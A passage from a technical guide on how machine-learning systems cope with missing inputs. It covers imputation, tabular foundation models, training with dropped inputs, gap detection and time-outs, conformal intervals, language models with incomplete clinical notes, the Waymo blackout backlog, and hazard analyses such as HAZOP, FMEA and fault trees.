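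An imputer's accuracy at restoring deleted values was only weakly related to classification performance, with a rank correlation of about 0.16 to 0.32 across the study's datasets. When missing rates changed, TabImpute, a pretrained imputer presented in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025), preserved 69.1% of the accuracy achieved on complete data, while filling in the mean preserved 70.4%. A team should therefore choose an imputer by the error of the final prediction.

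### Tabular foundation models

XGBoost was the strongest predictor in Le Morvan and Varoquaux's comparison, but Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks with small and medium-sized tables. These models are trained in advance on a very large number of other tables, often synthetic. They take the labelled training rows together with the new case and return a prediction in one pass, without further training on that table.

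TabPFN-3 adds an indicator to each cell showing whether it is empty, so it needs no imputer. In *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction*, Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues (2026) found that two similar models, TabICLv2 and TabFM, instead replace missing values with column means without warning. The researchers added indicators themselves. A team that switches from TabPFN to one of these models could lose the information about which values were missing without noticing.

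Specialised methods for missing data may add little to a model that already accepts incomplete tables. In *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026), one such method, PFN-Flow, performed about as well as TabPFN did on the raw, incomplete tables, at least when values were missing completely at random (MCAR).

These models can still fail when the new case is incomplete in a different way from the rows supplied with it. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, gave six models intact records of gut bacteria and asked them to classify altered records. Every kind of change reduced performance, even though the bacteria most useful for the diagnosis were never altered. Replacing zeros with plausible amounts taken from other people's records did the most harm. Adding zeros hurt the foundation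 models more than it hurt a random forest. Each change also rescaled the rest of the record, so the new values may not have caused the whole drop in performance.

Software could avoid the mismatch by leaving the missing column out of the training rows as well. This creates a submodel for that pattern of missing data on the spot, without training. It takes longer because the model has to process the training rows again instead of reusing the results it stored for the full table.

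A model trained without gaps can do badly when values are missing in use. *Data Language Models* (2026) presents a foundation model called Schema-1 and compares it with others on 15 datasets, with random gaps only in the test data. With 70% of values missing, Schema-1 had an AUROC of 0.88, while XGBoost with mean filling fell from 0.92 on complete data to 0.64. Schema-1's developers ran this comparison themselves, and XGBoost would probably have lost much less if its training data had also contained gaps.

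### Keeping development compatible with use

The method that handles missing values best during development is of no use if the hospital can't run it. Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated what happens when development, validation and use handle missing values differently. Each simulated patient had two predictors, and the average risk of the outcome was 20%. One predictor was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, under five missingness mechanisms that could differ between development and validation. They repeated each of the 600 scenarios 100 times, each time with 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for validation.

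The methods were dropping incomplete records, filling in the mean, imputing by regression, using multiple imputation with or without the outcome, and fitting a submodel for each pattern of missing values. For each planned use, the researchers measured degradation and validation bias. Degradation is the gap in performance between the fitted model and the true model that generated the data, when both handle missing values as planned. Validation bias is the difference between performance estimated in validation and performance in the planned use.

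If the hospital will run the model only on complete inputs, the simulation results support developing and validating it on complete data or with multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If the hospital will accept missing inputs, the safest choice is to handle them the same way in development, validation and use. For example, every model developed without mean filling was less well calibrated when used with it. Even multiple imputation with the outcome gave biased validation results when a value's absence depended on the value itself.

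A mismatch can make the estimated error far too low. In the earlier example with the outcome X₁ + X₂, multiple imputation that includes the outcome restores the statistical properties of complete data, so it would give an estimated error of 0.10 for cases without X₂. If the hospital's software then fills in zero, the actual error for these cases is 1.10.

Such mismatches are common in published models. Tsvetanova and colleagues cite QRISK, a British model for the risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but in practice the software replaces missing values with the mean or the most common category. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a model should ideally have two versions, one for complete and one for incomplete records.

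Validation bias depended mostly on how the validators handled missing values and much less on how the developers had. A hospital that tests an existing model should therefore handle missing values in the test as it will in practice, even if the developers handled them differently.

In the lung-surgery records, where 204 of the 6,600 patients died within 90 days, validation with regression imputation gave results close to those with multiple imputation. Mean filling, submodels and dropping incomplete records gave quite different results. The registry had already removed variables with more than 20% of values missing, which may have reduced the differences.

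Validation bias is zero by definition when validation and use handle missing data the same way, so the simulation could only measure the bias of the other combinations. It also covered only logistic regression with very large samples. The practical advice to use regression imputation or submodels when records will be incomplete is still sound, because a hospital can run either without the original patients' data.

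Researchers can also create a mismatch by collecting data too carefully. Catoire and colleagues warn that a study may fill gaps with measurements that will be unavailable in practice, so that its missingness mechanism differs from the clinic's. This missingness shift can cancel the advantage of a pattern-aware model.

### Models that learn to avoid missing values

Another approach is to train a model so that it seldom needs an absent value. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define a model's missingness reliance ρ as the share of cases in which it has to use at least one missing or imputed value. Training then minimises

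prediction error + α·ρ,

where α sets how much accuracy the developers will give up to reduce reliance. (This α is unrelated to the confidence in NANO.) In a decision tree, each possible question receives a penalty that grows with the number of cases at that point for which the answer is missing.

The main example compares two decision trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree starts with hippocampal volume from a brain scan, which is missing for 77% of patients, and has an AUROC of 0.74. The missingness-avoiding tree starts with a cognitive test and uses the scan only if the score is low. Patients with low scores have all had a scan, so this tree never needs a value that is missing, and its AUROC is 0.73.

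On data from 1,337 patients with suspected dementia, the results for four types of model were as follows:

| Type of model | Ordinary AUROC | Ordinary reliance | Avoiding AUROC | Avoiding reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.720 | 64.1% | 0.684 | 11.8% |
| Decision tree | 0.727 | 11.7% | 0.741 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.750 | 66.1% | 0.780 | 3.2% |
| Boosted trees | 0.790 | 60.9% | 0.785 | 1.6% |

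Logistic regression had the larger loss, probably because it has to use an input for every patient or drop it, while a tree can use the input for only some patients. Stempfle and colleagues also accepted some loss in their selection rule by choosing the version that relied least on missing values among those that reached at least 95% of the best AUROC.

The method works only if other inputs can be used to predict when a value will be available. If values are missing completely at random, no order of questions can help. For example, if an input is missing 20% of the time and the model uses it in half of all cases, the model will need a missing value in at least 10% of cases. The method can also perform worse than missingness indicators when the absence of a value helps predict the outcome.

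A missingness shift can undo the benefit. If the hospital's scanner breaks down, the tree, as trained, will still require a scan for every patient with a low score. If the hospital starts scanning everyone, the tree will not use the new scans of patients with high scores. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not measure it, so a team should simulate the loss of each input that the model relies on.

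### Training with dropped inputs

Developers can also remove inputs during training so that the model learns to work without them. If they start with complete data and choose the gaps at random, the gaps contain no information about the outcome. The model then learns to predict from the observed values alone (the values-only target), because it can't use doctors' habits or sensor failures as clues. It is hard to decide which inputs to remove, and how often, without making the model less accurate when no inputs are missing.

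Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, remove whichever kind of input the model currently depends on most. Their two-armed robot receives camera images, a written instruction and the electric currents in its motors, which rise when an arm pushes against something. The model is a transformer, whose attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to the result. Each training step works as follows:

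1. In a random share of the examples, the training program replaces all features of one kind of input with zeros. It chooses the kind that had the largest share of attention in the previous step.
2. The model predicts the robot's commands from what is left.
3. The program adds up the attention weights on images, instruction and motor currents, and divides each sum by the total. This gives three shares p₁, p₂ and p₃.
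4. It calculates the loss, which is the error in the commands minus 0.001 × H, where H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ. H is largest when all three shares are equal, so the model gains slightly from balanced attention.
5. It updates the model and selects the input with the largest share for removal in the next step.

The probability of removal for each example is zero at the start of training, rises to 60% by step 60,000, begins to fall at step 240,000 and returns to zero at step 300,000. The model therefore finishes its training on complete inputs.

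The researchers tested the robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zipper. The robot plans its commands in short batches. To simulate intermittent vision loss, they removed the images from all three cameras with a probability of 10% each time it planned a batch. There were five trials for each task and condition:

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
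|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to plausibly be chance, but five trials give little evidence about any single task. With targeted dropout, successes at pulling out a plug rose from three to five when vision was intermittent, probably by luck. The robot also failed all five attempts to close a zipper with every input present, while the ordinary version succeeded three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that reduced dependence on vision may have made precise grasping harder.

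The experiment doesn't prove that targeting caused the improvement. The random version also lacked the reward for balanced attention, which in the targeted version had already evened out the attention shares before dropout began. When active, random dropout also removed the instruction in a third of steps, compared with 5% for targeted dropout. Simpler schemes can also work, as Suh and colleagues found when they trained a robot arm with camera blackouts.

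The test also closely matched the training, because both removed images by replacing their features with zeros. A frozen image would not produce those zeros unless a monitor detected the freeze and set the features to zero. Shikada and colleagues did not test long losses of vision either. Each batch had a 10% chance of being lost, so the robot lost two given consecutive batches only 1% of the time.

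### When only another source will help

No remedy inside the model can restore information that the remaining inputs don't contain. In the example with the outcome X₁ + X₂, even a perfect imputer leaves an error of 0.46 when X₂ is missing. Suppose a cheap backup sensor measures X₂ with an error variance of 0.09. Combined with the estimate from X₁, it reduces the remaining variance in X₂ from 0.36 to

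1/(1/0.36 + 1/0.09) = 0.072,

and the prediction error falls to 0.17. If the backup is unavailable in one gap in ten, the average error during gaps is about 0.20. If it shares a cable with the main sensor and always fails with it, the error stays at 0.46, and the money would have been better spent on a second cable.

A missing blood test result or form may arrive later. If the decision can wait an hour for the laboratory, a model designed for complete inputs may be better than any of these remedies.

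### A decision table

Comparisons by Windmann and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues showed that no remedy is best for every fault, so the table below gives only starting points. A team should test at least two candidates with gaps like those it expects in use, because validating with the wrong kind of gap can favour the wrong model, as Zhao and colleagues found for classifiers.

| Kind of gap | Missingness mechanism | Time to respond | Where to start |
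|---|---|---|---|
| A few lost readings in a stream | stable or changing | milliseconds | last value, moved towards the mean as it ages, with its age as an extra input |
| Scattered missing values in a table | stable | milliseconds to seconds | boosted trees with native handling, or a constant fill with indicators |
| Scattered missing values in a table | likely to change | seconds | regression imputation without indicators, or submodels fitted to all cases |
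| Scattered missing values, logistic regression | stable | seconds | regression imputation, used the same way in development, validation and use |
| A test that only some patients receive | stable, with clear rules for ordering it | seconds | a tree that avoids missing values |
| Far more missing values than in training | changing | seconds | retraining with simulated gaps at the new rate, or imputation trained for the prediction task |
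| A whole sensor, briefly | stable or changing | milliseconds | training with that sensor dropped |
| A whole sensor, for long periods | stable or changing | milliseconds | a second sensor with its own power and cable, and training with either one dropped |
| A result that will arrive later | stable or changing | an hour or more | waiting for the result, and a model for complete inputs |

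## Detecting a gap in operation and deciding what to do

A submodel for patients without a blood test helps only if a program detects that the test is missing and switches to the submodel. The system must also determine whether to continue, because even the best remedy may be too inaccurate for the case.

### Checks on each input

Five cheap checks cover the common faults:

- **Presence:** whether a value arrived.
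- **Age:** how long ago the source measured it.
- **Rate:** how many values arrived in the last minute, or what share of today's cases had the field filled in.
- **Range:** whether the value is physically possible.
- **Change:** whether the value varies as much as a working sensor's readings would.

A frozen stream passes the presence check because a value arrives every time, and it passes the range check if the stuck value is an ordinary one. The age check catches it only if the time stamp comes from the sensor. If a program further along repeats the last value and stamps it with the current time, an hour-old reading looks new. A counter that the sensor increases with each measurement solves this problem, unless the sensor itself is stuck and keeps counting. In that case only the change check can reveal the fault.

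The change check is easy for cameras. Electronic noise makes it practically impossible for two raw frames to match in every pixel, so an exact match means the image has frozen. The check is harder for slow, coarse readings. Suppose a thermometer reports once a minute to the nearest tenth of a degree, and in calm weather each reading has a 60% chance of equalling the previous one. If the calm weather lasts, an alarm set to 10 consecutive repeats will go off 3.5 times a day on a healthy sensor. An alarm set to 20 will go off about once in seven weeks, but will take 20 minutes to detect a real fault.

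### Setting a time-out

A time-out is the longest silence that the system accepts before it declares an input missing. Suppose a sensor in a car sends ten readings a second over a network that loses readings in bursts. A burst starts 100 times an hour and lasts five readings on average, so it continues from one reading to the next with probability 0.8. It reaches k readings with probability 0.8^(k−1), and a time-out of k readings therefore produces 100 × 0.8^(k−1) false alarms an hour. The last column gives the distance that the car travels at 100 km/h before the system notices a real failure:

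| Time-out | False alarms | Distance before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 41 an hour | 14 m |
| 1 second | 13 an hour | 28 m |
| 2 seconds | 1.4 an hour | 56 m |
| 3 seconds | one in 6.5 hours | 83 m |
| 4 seconds | one in 60 hours | 111 m |

If the cable fails once in 1,000 hours, a two-second time-out produces about 1,400 false alarms for each real failure, and people will soon ignore the alarm. A four-second time-out reduces this to 17 false alarms, but few cars can safely drive 111 metres without a sensor they need. The time-out must not exceed the longest gap the controller can tolerate, however many false alarms result.

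When no single time-out is acceptable, the system can use two. For example, it might ease off the accelerator after half a second and pull over after three seconds. Another option is to improve the network to shorten the bursts. If they averaged two readings instead of five, a one-second time-out would cause one false alarm every five hours instead of 13 every hour. The system also needs to wait before returning to normal operation, because if it resumes at the first good reading, it may switch back and forth throughout a run of bursts.

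The same trade-off affects slower systems that check data in daily batches. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues note in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* that these batches almost always contain some corrupted features, and that existing validation methods raise too many false alarms and need manual tuning.

### A gap that Google found by comparing data

Some gaps are easiest to find by comparing many cases from the running system with the training data. *TFX* (Modi, Koo and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from Google's Play app store, where a model ranked the apps shown to each visitor. Engineers compared the training data with the running system's logs from the same day. They found that a few features were present in every training example but missing from every log entry, and the system had kept recommending apps without them.

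In an online experiment, removing the mismatch raised the install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%. The paper's abstract attributes a 2% increase in app installs to better data and model analysis in general. The first claim is safer to quote because it comes from a controlled comparison and applies to one page.

Modi and colleagues also report that most bugs they saw changed a model's quality so drastically that loose alarm thresholds caught them. They add that they may have missed subtler bugs.

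### Whether the remaining inputs are enough

A missing input does not always matter. One way to check, described earlier, is to ask whether any possible value could change the decision, but this gives very unlikely values as much weight as likely ones. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, use a probability distribution instead. Their method has three steps:

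1. Multiple imputation draws 100 plausible sets of the patient's missing values, given the values that are available.
2. The model calculates a risk score for each set.
3. The program compares the 100 scores with the model's decision threshold. If all of them fall on the same side, the available inputs are sufficient. If they fall on both sides, the patient needs more tests.

One of their models predicts whether a patient will need a ventilator for more than 24 hours after heart surgery. It takes 12 inputs and has a threshold of 0.285. If a patient has not had a heart ultrasound and the 100 scores run from 0.04 to 0.19, all below the threshold, the ultrasound would probably not change the decision, but it could if the scores run from 0.21 to 0.40, on both sides of the threshold.

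Half of the inputs or fewer were sufficient for 86% of the 1,848 surgical patients in the test. The figure was 91% for a second model, which predicts death within ten years from 35 inputs. About 75% of the surgical patients did not need the ultrasound. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the 86% and 91% figures are based on an idealised assumption that the most informative inputs arrive first. In a hospital, the order depends on the laboratory and the ward, so the models will usually need more inputs.

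Even when all 100 scores lead to the same decision, the probability that another draw would change it could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The draws may also be wrong. The imputer learns from patients whose values were available, so if doctors skip a test for patients who look well, its draws for them will be based on patients who looked sicker. Jin and colleagues checked their imputer by hiding known values and comparing them with the draws. The imputer did well, but this check can't detect errors in draws for values that nobody measured.

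Having enough inputs guarantees at most the full model's performance, which may be modest. With all 12 inputs, the ventilation model finds 67% of the patients who will need prolonged ventilation and correctly clears 94% of the others. The paper's text gives 94% as the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, but its results table gives 57%. Only 57% is plausible. Of every 1,000 patients, about 100 need prolonged ventilation. The model would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 54 of the other 900, so about 55% of its positive predictions would be correct.

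The method also identifies patients for whom more data would not help much. In the mortality study, 233 of 2,689 people needed more than half of the inputs. Even with every input, the model's AUROC for this group was 0.46, no better than guessing, compared with 0.87 for everyone else. Part of this gap arises because the method selects people whose scores are close to the threshold, and similar scores are hard to rank. But accuracy was also lower, at 54% against 81%. Ordering the missing tests for these people would settle the model's decision without making it reliable, so they need other information or a doctor's judgement.

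### Prediction intervals that hold only on average

When a model predicts a number, the system can report a range that widens as information is lost. Conformal prediction calculates such a range for any model. A simple version sets aside 99 cases that played no part in training and measures the size of the model's error on each. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If it is 0.65, the system reports every new prediction as plus or minus 0.65. The true value will then fall within the range at least 90% of the time, provided that new cases come from the same process as the 99. This percentage is called the coverage.

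Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee still holds after imputation, under any missingness mechanism and with almost any imputation method. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much lower for a particular pattern of missing inputs.

The earlier example with the outcome X₁ + X₂ illustrates the problem. The best prediction has an error variance of 0.10 with both inputs and 0.46 without X₂. If X₂ is missing at random in 20% of cases and the errors are normally distributed, a single margin of 0.65 gives the following coverage:

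| Inputs | Share of cases | Coverage with ±0.65 | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 80% | 96% | 0.52 |
| X₁ only | 20% | 66% | 1.12 |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | |

Average coverage exactly matches the target, but when X₂ is missing, a third of the intervals do not contain the true value. If an outage removes X₂ from every case, overall coverage falls to 66%, because the new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases.

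Zaffran and colleagues correct for this by giving the calibration cases the same gaps as the new case. When a case arrives without X₂, the program hides X₂ in the calibration cases, recalculates the errors and uses the resulting margin, here about 1.12. It has to leave out calibration cases that lack some other input. A second version keeps those cases by adding their gaps to the new case's, which makes the intervals wider than necessary.

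Both versions were used to predict the level of platelets (cells that help blood to clot) in 28,855 trauma patients from seven inputs. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell below the 90% target even for patients with complete records. Matching the gaps raised coverage above 90% for those patients.

The proof for this remedy assumes that values are missing completely at random (MCAR), because hiding a test result doesn't reproduce a doctor's decision not to order the test. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), Fan, Park and colleagues therefore fill in the missing values in the calibration cases, hide the inputs that are missing from the new case, and give more weight to the cases that resemble patients with that pattern of missing inputs. The weights are estimates, and errors in them can lower the coverage.

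In *Beyond Imputation*, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested how much coverage varies when predicting the length of intensive care stays, using 2,331 test cases with 50 observation patterns. A method that used imputed values and missingness indicators had an average coverage of 89%, close to the 90% target, but 27 of the 50 patterns fell below the target. That count is weak evidence, since roughly half the patterns would fall below the target by chance if the true coverage were 90% for all of them. The average shortfall is stronger evidence. It was 4.9 percentage points for this method and less than 0.5 for their own, which uses decision trees that accept missing values and produced intervals of nearly the same length.

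Rare patterns remain a problem for any such method. The tree-based method covered less than 85% of cases only for patterns that hardly ever occurred in the calibration data. A separate 90% margin for one pattern needs at least nine calibration cases with that pattern. With fewer, only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee, so the system should not claim 90% coverage for that pattern.

### Choosing a response

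Once the system knows what is missing and how much it matters, it has seven possible responses:

| Response | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal | the missing input is very unlikely to change the decision | the estimate of the missing value is wrong |
| Widen the uncertainty | the user can act on a range | the range holds only on average |
| Obtain the input | a test or question can settle the decision in time | treatment waits for a result that changes nothing |
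| Switch model | the team has tested another model for this pattern | that model needs an input that has also failed |
| Abstain | someone else can decide without the model | other software reads the empty output as a value |
| Hand over to a person | someone is free and has time to understand the case | too many cases need help at once |
| Move to a safe state | the system can reach that state without the input | the stopped system endangers or blocks others |

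The risk listed in the abstention row caused the false positives in the Cloudflare outage. Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. In the invented group of 1,000 patients with possible brain injuries, a model that abstained whenever the medication field was empty would decline only 150 patients, but 60 of the 100 injured patients would be among them. An assessor should therefore report how many cases the model declines and what happens to them.

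Keeping the original model can work better than switching to a submodel. Jin and colleagues compared submodels with the average of the 100 risk scores from their full model. The average ranked patients better in most comparisons, and the submodels' performance fluctuated markedly when few inputs were available. When a gap affects a single case, averaging may be easier if the imputer runs fast enough.

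### Language models with incomplete records

When a large language model reads a doctor's notes directly, there is no empty field to show that information is missing. If a note does not mention confusion, the patient may have been alert or nobody may have asked. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a way to distinguish these cases. A language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest scores that the unknown findings allow. The system asks a question only if the answer could change the patient's risk category.

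For example, the qSOFA score for patients with a suspected infection gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and two or more points mean high risk. If the note records fast breathing and low blood pressure, the patient is at high risk with or without confusion. If it records fast breathing and normal blood pressure, the score is 1 or 2, and the system has to ask about confusion. Treating the unknown finding as normal would put this patient in the lower category.

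On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases with six such scores, this method chose the right category 99.4% of the time. Asking about every missing finding was equally accurate but took 1.78 questions per case instead of 0.92. Treating missing findings as normal lowered accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. A simulated clinician answered the questions, so the results are weak evidence of how often a busy doctor would answer. Real cases often need questions too, since only 52% of 584 real case reports contained enough information to determine the category.

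A model that writes free text may guess at missing information instead of asking for it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) withheld the second half of a user's last message and recorded answers that still gave confident advice, including a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression. Automated grading can miss this problem. A panel of three human raters, including the study's author, judged 23 of 50 sampled responses inappropriate, but GPT-5.5, acting as an automatic judge, accepted 16 of those 23. A team that relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that its model handles missing information well.

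Telling a model to ask questions may not be enough. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and let them request information one item at a time. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may both ask more and reason better, so the correlation does not prove that asking more would make a given model more accurate. Vera Zúñiga's method avoids the problem by having code choose the questions, but it works only where a fixed formula defines the decision.

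### When a whole fleet needs help at once

Stopping is a common fallback for vehicles, but whether it is safe depends on where they stop and how many do so. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The missing input was the colour of the traffic lights, as the cars' own sensors had not failed.

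*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But so many of them asked for confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

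An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 100 cars share two operators, and each request takes one minute. Normally each car asks for help once every two hours, so the operators are busy less than half the time. In a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only two requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes, and it stands still for 40 of them. Keeping up would take about nine operators. Waymo declined to disclose its actual ratio of operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

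*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. (SFCTA's summary of the hearing gives more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.) In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on. In the other 4%, or about 64 stops, someone may have had to retrieve the car.

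A few of the stopped cars did a lot of harm, although a success rate of 96% would look good in a test report. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others hindered firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the power cut. Waymo told the state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The city's records probably miss some incidents, because staff put emergencies before paperwork.

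The power cut also overloaded the people who could have moved the cars. Emergency calls rose by about 40%. Dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo says it suspended the service at 5:55 pm, but this did not clear the streets immediately, and most reports of problem cars came between 6 and 8 pm.

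According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately.

Waymo's director of product management has since told the city that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to contact remote staff, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck for a fault the company has identified, but a different fault could still cause many cars to request help at once.

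An assessor should therefore estimate how many units each common-cause failure in the inventory would affect, how long the available staff would need to help them all, and where the units would wait in the meantime. The same calculation applies to a hospital model that refers every patient without a blood test to a doctor. The model might refer five patients an hour on an ordinary day, but during a laboratory outage it would refer every new patient.

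## Combining the measured loss with the consequences of failure

By this stage an assessor knows how often an input goes missing, how much worse the model performs without it, and how reliably the system detects the gap. None of these results shows how often someone will get hurt. Engineers have several methods of hazard analysis for making that connection.

For example, a car might brake automatically for people in its path, using a learned model to detect them in front-camera images and radar data while a driver supervises. Occasionally the images stop arriving for about ten seconds. A monitor should then detect the gap and alert the driver.

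### Guide words for an absent input

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, begins with what should happen and asks how reality could deviate from it. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, such as the flow of images from the camera to the model, and applies a list of guide words to each. For every deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, hazards and remedies. At 50 km/h, the first entries for the camera might be:

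| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | no images arrive | the model has only radar and may overlook a person |
| Part of | the lower half of each image is missing | the model overlooks a child close to the car |
| Late | images arrive a second old | the car starts braking 14 metres too late |
| Other than | the last image repeats | the road looks empty when it isn't |

The list makes a team think about faults that nobody has logged yet. But it doesn't show how often each fault occurs, and a team that considers one deviation at a time can easily overlook two that occur together.

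In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) applied the method to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock. They list transient and permanent losses of sensor data separately. A single entry for "no data" would have hidden that the two lead to different hazards. A transient loss leads to an erratic trajectory, because the current pushes the vehicle while it takes no action. Their remedies are acoustic guidance as a second source, a route planned in advance, and keeping a safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. A permanent loss leads to insufficient power, presumably because the vehicle keeps searching for the dock until its battery runs down. Their remedy is a camera monitor that checks for blank images, though it would not detect a frozen image.

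Qi and colleagues extend the analysis to the model's development and inner layers, adding guide words such as "incomplete" and "perturbed". They connect some of the causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches a probability to each link, but they chose the probabilities only for illustration. They acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective, so two teams might produce different lists.

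### Missing values in patient records

Missing data can create a hazard in a medical model before anyone uses it. *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) analyses a system that predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of hypertension (high blood pressure). The training data came from Bradford in England and had more than 42,000 rows, one per visit, with over 14,000 kinds of entry. Typically, more than half the values of an entry were missing. The team selected 20 entries and filled the gaps by bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict each missing value. Body mass index (BMI) was the trained model's most important input.

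They then applied guide words to the BMI data used for training. "Part of" covers BMI values missing from some records because staff did not always record them. Depending on how developers fill these gaps, the model may perform poorly for patients with a high or low BMI. "No" covers an ethnic group with no patients in the data, which imputation can't repair. "Early" covers BMI values that were out of date by the time of the diagnosis, which can make the model underestimate the risk.

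The analysis links these faults to two hazards. If the model wrongly reports a high risk, a patient may take unnecessary medication, with side effects that range from a cough to dangerous swelling. If it wrongly reports a low risk, a patient may go untreated and have a heart attack or stroke. The remedies include better recording of BMI, showing the doctor similar patients from the training data, and the doctor's conversation with the patient.

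Ryan Conmy and colleagues did not compare bag imputation with other methods on their data, so their claim that it reduces bias rests on earlier work. They also analysed only training data, and suggest a similar analysis of the records that the finished model receives. This second analysis is necessary because software that fills in an average BMI for a heavy patient can make the model output a low risk, no matter how good its training data were.

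The team considered it infeasible to estimate the likelihood of a wrong prediction for each patient, or to estimate the overall likelihood accurately, and instead looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage. That is a reasonable way to improve a system, but a hospital can't tell from the result whether missing BMI values would cause one harmful error a year or a hundred.

### Why multiplying scores can mislead

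Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part of a system or step of a process can fail and what would follow. The team scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, often from 1 to 10, with a high detection score for a fault that is hard to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply the method to eleven steps in the development of a model. For dropped messages, one of their examples, they recommend buffering, resending lost data and checking against other sensors.

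FMEA adds a ranking, but the ranking can be arbitrary. The scores are ordinal, which means that a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a team scores two faults of the car's camera:

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 6 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Frozen image | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

The black image ranks first. On a slightly different scale, the frequency of freezing might have scored 3 instead of 2. The product for freezing would then be 216 and freezing would rank first, even though it would still be the rarer fault and the car would be the same. The product also obscures how much a change in score matters. If each step on the occurrence scale means that a fault is ten times as frequent, a rise from 2 to 3 increases the product by half, but a rise from 8 to 9 increases it by only an eighth.

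A team can still use the scores to organise its discussion, as long as it reviews every severe failure, however low the product of its scores. FMEA also treats failures one at a time. If the camera and its monitor share a power supply, one fault can disable both, but the analysis may list their failures on separate lines that each look harmless.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the harmful event and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. For the car, the top event is a failure to brake for a person. In one branch, the camera works but the model fails to detect the person. In another, the images are missing, the model fails to detect the person, the monitor doesn't detect the gap, and the driver doesn't brake. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025)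 contrasts fault trees with event trees, which run forward from an initial event, such as the loss of the images, to its possible outcomes.

Both kinds of tree use probabilities instead of scores and can represent joint failures. But they contain only the causes somebody thought of, so it makes sense to do a HAZOP first.

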